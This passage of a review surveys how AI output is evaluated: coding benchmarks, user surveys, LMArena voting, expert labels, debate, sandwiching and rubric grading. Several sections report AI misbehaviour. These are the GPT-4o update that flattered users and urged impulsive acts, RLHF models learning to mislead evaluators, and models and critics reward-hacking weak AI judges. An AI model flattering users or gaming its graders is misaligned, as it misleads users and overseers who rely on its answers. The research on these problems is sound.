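| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
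| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Models that scored similarly on the easier version scored further apart on the harder one. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 49.1%. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the same comparison, though Carbon ran at a lower effort setting.

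A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of Fable's changes that clear them all must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle flaws in the merged code. METR's maintainers likewise rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted. Fable's score therefore isn't the share of its changes that maintainers would merge, and a score below 50% doesn't show that the best models write worse code than typical human contributors.

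Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because SWE-2 is its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% score on version 1.1. SWE-2 scored much lower on version 2.0, so the company probably did not design the new test to make its product look good. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the benchmark from outside the company but takes its results from Cognition's data.

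### How novices and professionals check AI work

Many people now make software by describing what they want to an AI, running the result and asking for changes, a practice called vibe coding. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do this, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professional developers.

All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and the survey found no significant difference between them on any of six questions about quality. They differed more in how they deal with the flaws. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to say that they sometimes give up on fixing a problem because they can't understand the AI's code. Their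 median agreement was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2 for professionals.

So non-developers may know that AI code often has hidden faults without being able to find them. Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap. However, the survey asked about AI code in general, so it can't show how well people would judge a particular program. Two people who agree that AI code is often fragile can still disagree about whether a given program is safe to use.

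Practice at writing code without AI seems to be what matters. People who did more of it each week checked AI code more often and were less likely to respond to an error by just asking the AI to try again. Once the analysis controlled for this practice and for how much and how long people had used vibe coding, being a professional no longer predicted either habit. Professional experience is still relevant, because much of the difference between professionals and everyone else is in how many hours they code without AI, and nearly half of the non-developers never did so.

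People's accounts of their own habits can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is instead based on watching people work. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company spent 30 minutes on the same data analysis with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data science experience.

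The task, which the company had used in hiring, was to predict which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, as participants were told, so they had to invent a substitute label, which the agent tended to do badly. For example, it might label employees as having left if their meetings had dropped off, then use the number of meetings to predict who would leave. This mistake, called label leakage, makes the model look extremely accurate because the label it predicts was defined using the same meeting data.

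Fifteen people produced a working model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed. Seven of the nine novices with a working model made the mistake, as did four of the six experts, so expertise did little to prevent it. Two novices had AI agents check the work, and the agents didn't catch it either. The AI model that helped the researchers grade the results also missed it, which is one reason they verified every grade by hand.

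Expertise made more difference to how well people understood what they had made. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own analysis and novices 22%, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. People who stayed closely involved understood more but finished less. Two designers completed the whole task but could answer none of the questions about their analysis. A manager who saw only the finished documents might well have preferred the designers' work to that of an expert data scientist who understood everything but had completed an eighth of the task.

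People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their work was no more complete or valid.

A separate exercise without AI suggests why some mistakes survive a review. Participants looked for flaws in an analysis that someone else had supposedly finished. Most people spotted a flaw when it was visible in the text, such as a plan to leave out everyone who hadn't adopted a product (70% in that case). Nobody noticed that the conclusion discussed a negative correlation when the results showed practically none, a mistake they could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers.

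With only 20 people from one company, the study is better for suggesting explanations than for measuring how common they are. Half an hour is also very little time for a task that job applicants had several days to do. But it gives a reason for caution about surveys. Before the session, participants said how involved they usually are when they work with AI. Seven of the 12 novices turned out to be less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The experts, on average, were about as involved as they had said. If non-developers also overstate how carefully they check code, the real difference between them and professionals may be larger than the one Fawzy and colleagues found. (The task was unfamiliar, though, and people may behave differently in their usual work.)

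Developers also tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when they mainly want to finish, as Määttä, Arif and colleagues note in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026). The team plans to interview 20 to 50 professionals about when they read AI code closely and when they accept it without doing so.

### Public votes on LMArena

The best-known public judgments of AI come from LMArena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or for a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers.

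LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, and puts the scores on the scale used for chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties. The method can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly, because it also uses their results against other models.

LMArena voters write the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, unlike most people recruited for experiments. But people often ask about things they don't know, and then they can't tell whether the answer is right. LMArena doesn't identify which voters have relevant training, so its overall ranking can't be split into expert and lay opinion.

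In 2024, the site's founders had graduate students recheck a small sample of votes, looking up facts where necessary. Leaving out ties, the students agreed with the public 72% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that the public's votes were only somewhat less reliable than those of careful judges. However, the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, so the better answer was probably often obvious. Agreement may well be lower for comparisons between two of today's best models. The students also weren't specialists in the subjects of the prompts.

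Voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024 LMArena added an adjustment for style, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. In the notation used earlier for reward models, the log-odds that answer 1 wins become

(r₁ − r₂) + β × (style₁ − style₂)

where β measures how much voters reward that feature of style, and there is one such term for each feature. The scores r then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and had the same amount of formatting. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

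The adjustment can go too far or not far enough. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one left out, and the adjustment removes part of the credit for that. It also can't correct for qualities it doesn't measure, so an answer that compliments the user keeps any votes it gained by doing so.

LMArena also ranks models on harder prompts. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had been about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts, but it fell well behind when LMArena introduced this ranking in May 2024. In November 2025 LMArena added a ranking based only on expert-level prompts, roughly one in twenty of the total. The "expert" label applies to the prompt rather than the voter, and a language model assigns it. Many of these prompts probably come from people who know the subject, but a student can paste in an exam question and vote for whichever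 answer looks more impressive.

The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published in April 2025. They reported that LMArena let some large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. They also found that large companies received far more of the voting data than developers of open models, and that training on such data can substantially improve results on similar prompts.

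LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, that its policy had been public for a year, and that some of the critics' figures were wrong. It also argued that a lucky score doesn't last, because a published model keeps collecting new votes. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a company that uses many private tests to find out what voters like.

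Meta's Llama 4 shows how much style might improve a model's place in LMArena's ranking. In April 2025, an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation came second. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The version Meta released later came in 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. The voters weren't necessarily mistaken, since they may have enjoyed the chatty answers more, but their votes were weak evidence about the model that people could download.

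### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it, and some shared conversations in which it applauded dangerous decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

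OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It didn't publish a test isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so this is an informed explanation from people with access to the records rather than a measurement.

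Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The standard evaluations also looked good. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for flattery, so the testers had only their impressions as evidence. The company sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer shortly after reading it. It doesn't record whether the user later quit a job on the chatbot's encouragement and regretted it, and most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Yet the people who exposed the chatbot's flattery within days were largely ordinary users. Someone may enjoy a single compliment and give it a thumbs-up. A user who gets one in every conversation, or sees the chatbot call a stranger's terrible idea brilliant, has much better evidence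 that the praise is worthless.

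## Experiments on training and testing AI with human labels

Researchers can't tell from the GPT-4o update how much of the flattery came from users' ratings, but they could measure how much the choice of judges matters in a controlled experiment. They would collect expert and lay labels for the same pairs of AI answers, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and compare the two copies on questions with known answers. No published experiment appears to have done this with AI output. Some studies do parts of it, and others test whether non-experts can judge better with help.

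### Expert and lay labels for the same answers

Replacing users' votes with physicians' verdicts would change many labels. *ClinAlign* (2026) started from real users' prompts, each with competing AI answers and the user's choice between them. Three physicians independently relabelled each of 7,034 medical pairs. The physicians matched the user's choice only 60% to 64% of the time and agreed with one another more often. Physicians have to guess what a user meant to ask, so not every mismatch is the user's mistake.

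The MultiPref dataset already contains most of the data needed for the missing experiment. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of AI answers, each labeled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field. Its official labels merge all four by majority vote, which hides any difference between the groups.

Merging also hides how often people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators preferred opposite answers in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even excluding pairs where nobody had a strong preference. Most of the disagreements in MultiPref and a second dataset involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in the other dataset. The 39% includes disagreement within each group as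 well as between experts and crowdworkers, so it doesn't show how much the two groups differ.

Reward models trained on these labels favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote didn't fix this. So if experts and laypeople disagreed about an answer, a developer using a standard reward model would get a confident score with no sign of the disagreement.

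*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) comes closest to the missing experiment. Researchers trained the same small language model separately on labels from experts, from crowdworkers at two outside vendors, and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The task was to list the uses that a review mentions for a product. Both models trained on crowdworkers' labels did significantly worse than the others, probably because the crowdworkers had listed so few uses. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when laypeople label carefully but prefer different answers from experts.

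### Training on fallible approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model to win approval can make time-limited evaluators approve more of its answers without making more of them correct.

Later work at Google DeepMind found the same problem with an AI judge, and a partial remedy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was right, and its approval was the only reward, apart from penalties for bad formatting. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, which peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets better at earning the reward without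 getting better at the task.

The remedy was to add a critic. The same model also learned to play a second role, in which it read a solution and told the judge what was wrong with it. If a share r of the judge's votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The critic therefore gained by pointing out mistakes that the judge would have missed. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak through much more training. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

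(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop training.

Critics can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner, though letting the solver reply to the critic made up for it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. All these judges were AI models, so it is uncertain whether critics would help people as much.

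### Sandwiching

Human judges most need help where nobody can check the AI's answers, but there researchers can't tell whether the help worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, now known as sandwiching. It uses a model whose knowledge falls between that of two groups of people, exceeding the non-experts' but not the experts'. The non-experts supervise the model with some form of help, such as a conversation with it or a critique of its answers. The experts check the result only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert and under expert supervision measures how good the help is.

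In an early test, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

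That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anybody evaluating anything. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right a share m of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get

k + (1 − k) × m

which is k × (1 − m) more than the model alone. If the person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 75% right, the pair scores 82.5%. If the model gets 95% right, the pair scores 96.5%, and the person has added only 1.5 points. So this kind of help fades as models improve.

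Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

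Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, or 37.5%. From the overall score, they must have correctly answered only about 82% of the questions that it got right. Each person faced three questions that the model got right for every one that it got wrong, so participants lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained. Some of the gains were also luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had changed its answer during the conversation and supported the correct one.

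Before the conversation, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they did better on the questions the model got wrong, apparently because they were less inclined to side with it in general. The prospect of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, people looked online for evidence about long answers by GPT-4, and some also received GPT-4's advice on how to check them. The advice didn't help overall. After an hour of checking, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong, so giving labelers time for research can make them more confident in their mistakes.

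### Debate in front of human judges

In AI safety research, debate means that two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but without that advantage it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

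In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 non-experts and several AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

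Judges picked an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
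| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Judges were more accurate after a debate (p = 0.028), but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the true final accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 68%. The debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges may have ended up little more accurate than chance.

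Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy more, with groups reaching 65.3% when the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. Letting people discuss the question before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only about 28% of the verdicts. A developer could discard the less confident labels, but would then learn little about the hardest questions.

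Debate had no consistent effect on the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, the small open model Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that could be due to chance. Even before any debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were far more accurate than people were after one. Part of that gap comes from choosing people so that half held false beliefs, but non-experts may not be the best available judges even with help.

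The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate because it argues for the wrong answer so often. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people whose beliefs about COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. So debate does protect people against a persuasive liar. But most chatbots argue for the answer they would give anyway, which is usually right. Debate would have to help people do better than simply trusting such a chatbot, which the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment failed to do.

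### Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, has physicians write down what a good answer should and shouldn't contain before anyone sees an answer, whereas GDPval has professionals compare finished work. HealthBench covers about 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds points for something the answer should do or subtracts them for something harmful. A language model checks the answer against every criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

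In an invented example, a rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting a home remedy first. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the home remedy scores (10 − 8) / 15, or about 13%, however kind and well organized it is. Grading with this rubric doesn't require knowing whether chest pain calls for an ambulance. The language model only has to check whether the answer mentions one, which is much easier.

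AI models are still poor at writing such rubrics themselves. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared AI-written rubrics with HealthBench's and found that the models captured the general intent but missed many of the detailed clinical criteria. The missing detail seems to matter in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on scores from AI-written rubrics for HealthBench prompts, and training worked better when the rubrics were written with a reference answer than without one. This is some of the most direct evidence that expert guidance improves a trained model, though the comparison is with unguided AI, not with laypeople.

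AI-written rubrics are improving. The method in *Rubricon* (2026) revises its rubrics over two rounds. A model trained on them scored higher on physicians' rubrics for 500 unseen prompts than one trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. But the same language model graded answers in both training and the final test, so the trained model's score would be too high if it had learned to exploit that grader's weaknesses. The experiment also didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics, so it can't show how far the AI-written ones still fall short of them.

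### LLM judges and the depth of expertise

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an LLM judge's agreement with experts depends on how closely the experts specialize in the question. The experts judged long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions in computer science. Four specialists (near-experts) judged reports on existing questions in or near their fields. Five specialists (deep experts) wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

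| What the judges compared | LLM judge agrees with near-experts | LLM judge agrees with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred report | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the four qualities below | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what the answer needs | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations are relevant | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a deep expert. They attribute this to deep experts having more specific expectations, for instance about how much evidence a claim needs. The last row fits that explanation, but the samples are too small to establish it. The near-experts made 60 comparisons and the deep experts 75, so the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups also judged different questions, and one of the AI systems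 was different.

A follow-up suggests that near-experts are easier to persuade than deep experts. When the LLM judge's relevance judgment differed from theirs and came with an explanation, near-experts adopted its answer more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the disagreement a matter of opinion. Researchers who show people an LLM's verdict before collecting theirs may therefore get inflated agreement, especially from people slightly outside their own specialty.

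LLM judges can match experts closely when the experts have agreed on explicit rules. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a method that the company Forum AI applied to AI answers about the news. Senior specialists explained how they judged examples, staff turned the explanations into written standards, and other experts applied the standards to new answers. Where those experts kept disagreeing, the team revised the wording. After these revisions, engineers adjusted an LLM judge until it reproduced the experts' labels.

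F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels that it finds. The judge scored 0.81 for classifying sources into six types and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. Two AI agents that devised their own standards did badly at finding unsuitable sources. Their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the calibrated judge.

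That comparison favours the calibrated judge, because Forum AI's experts had decided what counts as an unsuitable source and only that judge had their definition. The result shows that an AI won't infer a panel's rules from a short task description, but not that the rules are right or that the judge learned the experts' deeper reasoning. The calibrated judge did less well at rating the overall quality of an answer's sources, where its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

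Written rules helped far less when each expert had a personal standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, give business proposals the same scores as each of nine experts. AI systems had generated the proposals from patents. Even the best method for each expert matched that expert's exact score only 23% to 46% of the time. One method edited the model using a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one.

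The experts may not know exactly how they decide, or the criteria they described afterward may differ from the ones they used. The model was also small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the descriptions. The type of question also seems to matter. Averaged over the editing trials, the match was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. A judge can check much of a proposal's technical validity from the text, much as Forum AI's judge can check whether a source is a newspaper, but whether an idea is innovative depends on what else exists and on how much novelty the expert demands.

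### How disagreement among experts limits the labels

Experts often disagree even about fairly narrow questions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians marked whether each choice in a clinical case promoted, violated or didn't affect a value. Pairs of physicians gave the same answer 59% of the time. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts agreed on the better report, or on a tie, in 55% of comparisons. The LLM judge agreed with the experts in 51.6%, almost as often as they agreed with one another.

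Disagreement limits how high any judge can score. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each expert is right with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

p = a² + (1 − a)²

and, for experts who do better than guessing,

a = [1 + √(2p − 1)] / 2

If two experts agree 70% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would match a single expert's labels only about 82% of the time and be marked wrong on the rest. Using the majority vote of three experts raises this match rate to about 91%. The problem matters more as AI improves, because a model that is better than the experts can score worse than one that copies their mistakes.

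The calculation fails if experts make the same mistakes, because they will agree more often without being more accurate. It also assumes there is a right answer. Where there isn't one, majority voting may only suppress a reasonable minority. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, warns that a uniform group of experts can agree closely while sharing a bias, and notes that pooled labels from non-experts can be highly reliable on general tasks.

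Experts also disagree with their own earlier scores. Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight proposals, so the exact rate is very uncertain. If that rate held generally, a model that reproduced every original score would match just over a third of the new ones.

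This much noise can hide the effect researchers want to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a package of written research procedures improved AI-written analysis plans for a lung cancer study. Two experts rated 21 plans from 1 to 7. Plans made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points. Four reviewers with a general biomedical background also rated the plans, and for one model, Kimi K2.6, they saw an improvement of 1.68 points where the experts saw none. The package may have made that model's plans look better without improving them, but the comparison rests on three plans.

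A fairer test of an LLM judge is whether it agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses this test. Its three communication experts mostly agreed about how empathic a message was but sometimes reasonably disagreed, so the researchers did not treat their ratings as the truth.

Some questions are too broad for any single expert, but experts can still supply useful labels by ruling answers out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart failure without knowing which of three neurological diseases is to blame. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from labels like this. In the simplest case, a question has K options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. If the model picks the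 ruled-out option a share q of the time, its accuracy is

1 − (K − 1) × q

With four options and a q of 5%, the model is right about 85% of the time, even though no expert has given a full answer to any question. The estimate needs many more labels than an ordinary answer key because each label gives less information. It will also be too high if experts tend to rule out options that nobody would choose, since the model would rarely pick those options even when it was wrong.

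## Who should judge which kind of quality

When the people a developer hires to judge AI output disagree, whose verdict the developer should follow depends on the kind of quality in question. If a pharmacist and a patient disagree about a chatbot's answer, for example, the pharmacist knows more about drugs, but the patient has to understand the answer and act on it.

### Three roles for an annotator

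In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles that annotators (the people who rate or compare AI outputs) can play, and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

Designers can't read a million answers themselves, so they may hire annotators to judge as they would, and they can overrule any verdict they dislike. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

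Annotators can also provide evidence on questions whose answers don't depend on what the designers think. To check whether a dose is correct, the developer needs people who know about doses. A representative sample of the public is better evidence than any specialist on whether most people would find a joke offensive.

Finally, annotators can have the authority to decide questions that facts won't settle, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Reasonable people keep disagreeing about such questions, so the annotators' verdict counts because of whom they represent, much as a jury's does. Coyne thinks this authority requires a randomly chosen, representative group and a company that agrees to be bound by the result.

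| Role | Whom to hire | What disagreement among them means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Some have misunderstood the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Some are wrong |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Opinion is divided, which is part of the answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | There is a dispute to settle fairly, for example by a vote |

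Developers can defeat their own purpose by mixing these roles. If a company asks what the public finds offensive but drops every annotator who disagrees with its staff, it measures the staff's opinion instead. It may also appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping all the control. Vague instructions can also confuse annotators. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could reasonably have wondered whose idea of harmless to apply. Coyne suspects that this kind of confusion partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

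### One medical answer, several panels

Coyne mainly recommends splitting quality into parts and choosing the judges for each part separately. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The chatbot replies, warmly and in short sentences, that ibuprofen is fine if taken with food. But taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

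Accuracy here is a matter of fact, so the developer should ask pharmacists. A representative sample of the public adds nothing unless its members look up the answer.

Clarity is also a matter of fact, but it depends on what readers understand. The developer can test it by showing the answer to people who take warfarin and asking what they would now do. A pharmacist is a poor judge of clarity because she already knows the subject and can fill in whatever the answer leaves out. Nearly every patient would correctly report that the chatbot had told them they could take ibuprofen, so the answer is clear, which makes its bad advice more dangerous.

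Coyne would leave tone mostly to the company, because there is no correct tone and the chatbot is the company's product. That reasoning seems too hasty for medicine. Oncologists found GPT-4's messages about treatment decisions far more empathetic than cancer patients did. A company that relied on its own doctors would badly misjudge how its messages come across to patients. It may still choose a house style, but it needs to learn from patients how that style affects them.

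It is reasonable to give a representative panel the authority to decide whether the chatbot should answer questions about prescription drugs at all or send everyone to a pharmacist. People who worry about errors and people who can't easily reach a pharmacist may disagree about this even if they accept the same facts.

The developer still has to combine the verdicts. Suppose a warm but wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy, 95 for clarity and 90 for tone, while a stiff but correct one scores 100, 60 and 50. With equal weights, the correct answer wins 70 to 62. If accuracy gets a quarter of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the wrong answer wins 69 to 66. Adding the scores is a mistake whatever the weights, since clarity makes a wrong answer worse. It would be safer to treat accuracy as a condition that an answer must meet before the other scores count, as FrontierCode does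 with its blockers. Coyne leaves the weights open and notes that someone also has to decide who sets them.

### When a crowd beats an expert

Even for questions of fact, one expert may not be better than many laypeople. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about yes-or-no questions. The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, but falls toward zero if each is right less than half the time.

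Suppose the question is whether an answer contains an error. Each layperson is right 60% of the time and an expert 80%. A majority of 25 laypeople is right whenever at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ (k from 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.846

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick which k people are right. So 25 mediocre judges beat one good one, by about 85% to 80%.

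But some errors sound right to almost everyone without training. Suppose that on these items each layperson is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right about 15% of the time. If such items make up a share x of the total, the crowd's overall accuracy is

0.846 × (1 − x) + 0.154 × x

which falls to the expert's 80% when x is about 0.067. The expert therefore wins once roughly 7% of the items mislead laypeople. At that point the average layperson is still right 58.7% of the time, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would see almost no warning.

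The table compares some other panels with a single expert. It assumes that experts are right 80% of the time on every item.

| Panel | Ordinary items | Misleading items | A single expert wins if misleading items exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 laypeople | 85% | 15% | 7% |
| 101 laypeople | 98% | 2% | 19% |
| 25 laypeople and one expert with 3.4 votes | 89% | 34% | 16% |
| Three experts | 90% | 90% | Never |

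(The 3.4 votes come from the best weight for an independent judge of accuracy a, which is proportional to ln[a / (1 − a)]. That is 1.39 for the expert and 0.41 for each layperson.)

Adding more laypeople helps only up to a point. At best, a crowd of any size judges all the ordinary items correctly and all the misleading ones incorrectly, so the expert is more accurate whenever more than 20% of the items are misleading.

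These results depend heavily on how often laypeople judge ordinary items correctly. If they are right 58% of the time instead of 60%, a majority of 25 is right only 79% of the time, and the expert is more accurate even with no misleading items. If they are right 65% of the time, the expert is more accurate only once misleading items reach about 18%. The expert's skill on the misleading items matters less, since the threshold only rises from 5.5% to about 9% when the expert's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 60%.

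It also matters a lot that people judge independently. If all 25 base their votes on the same cue, such as how confident the answer sounds, those votes together are worth little more than one person's.

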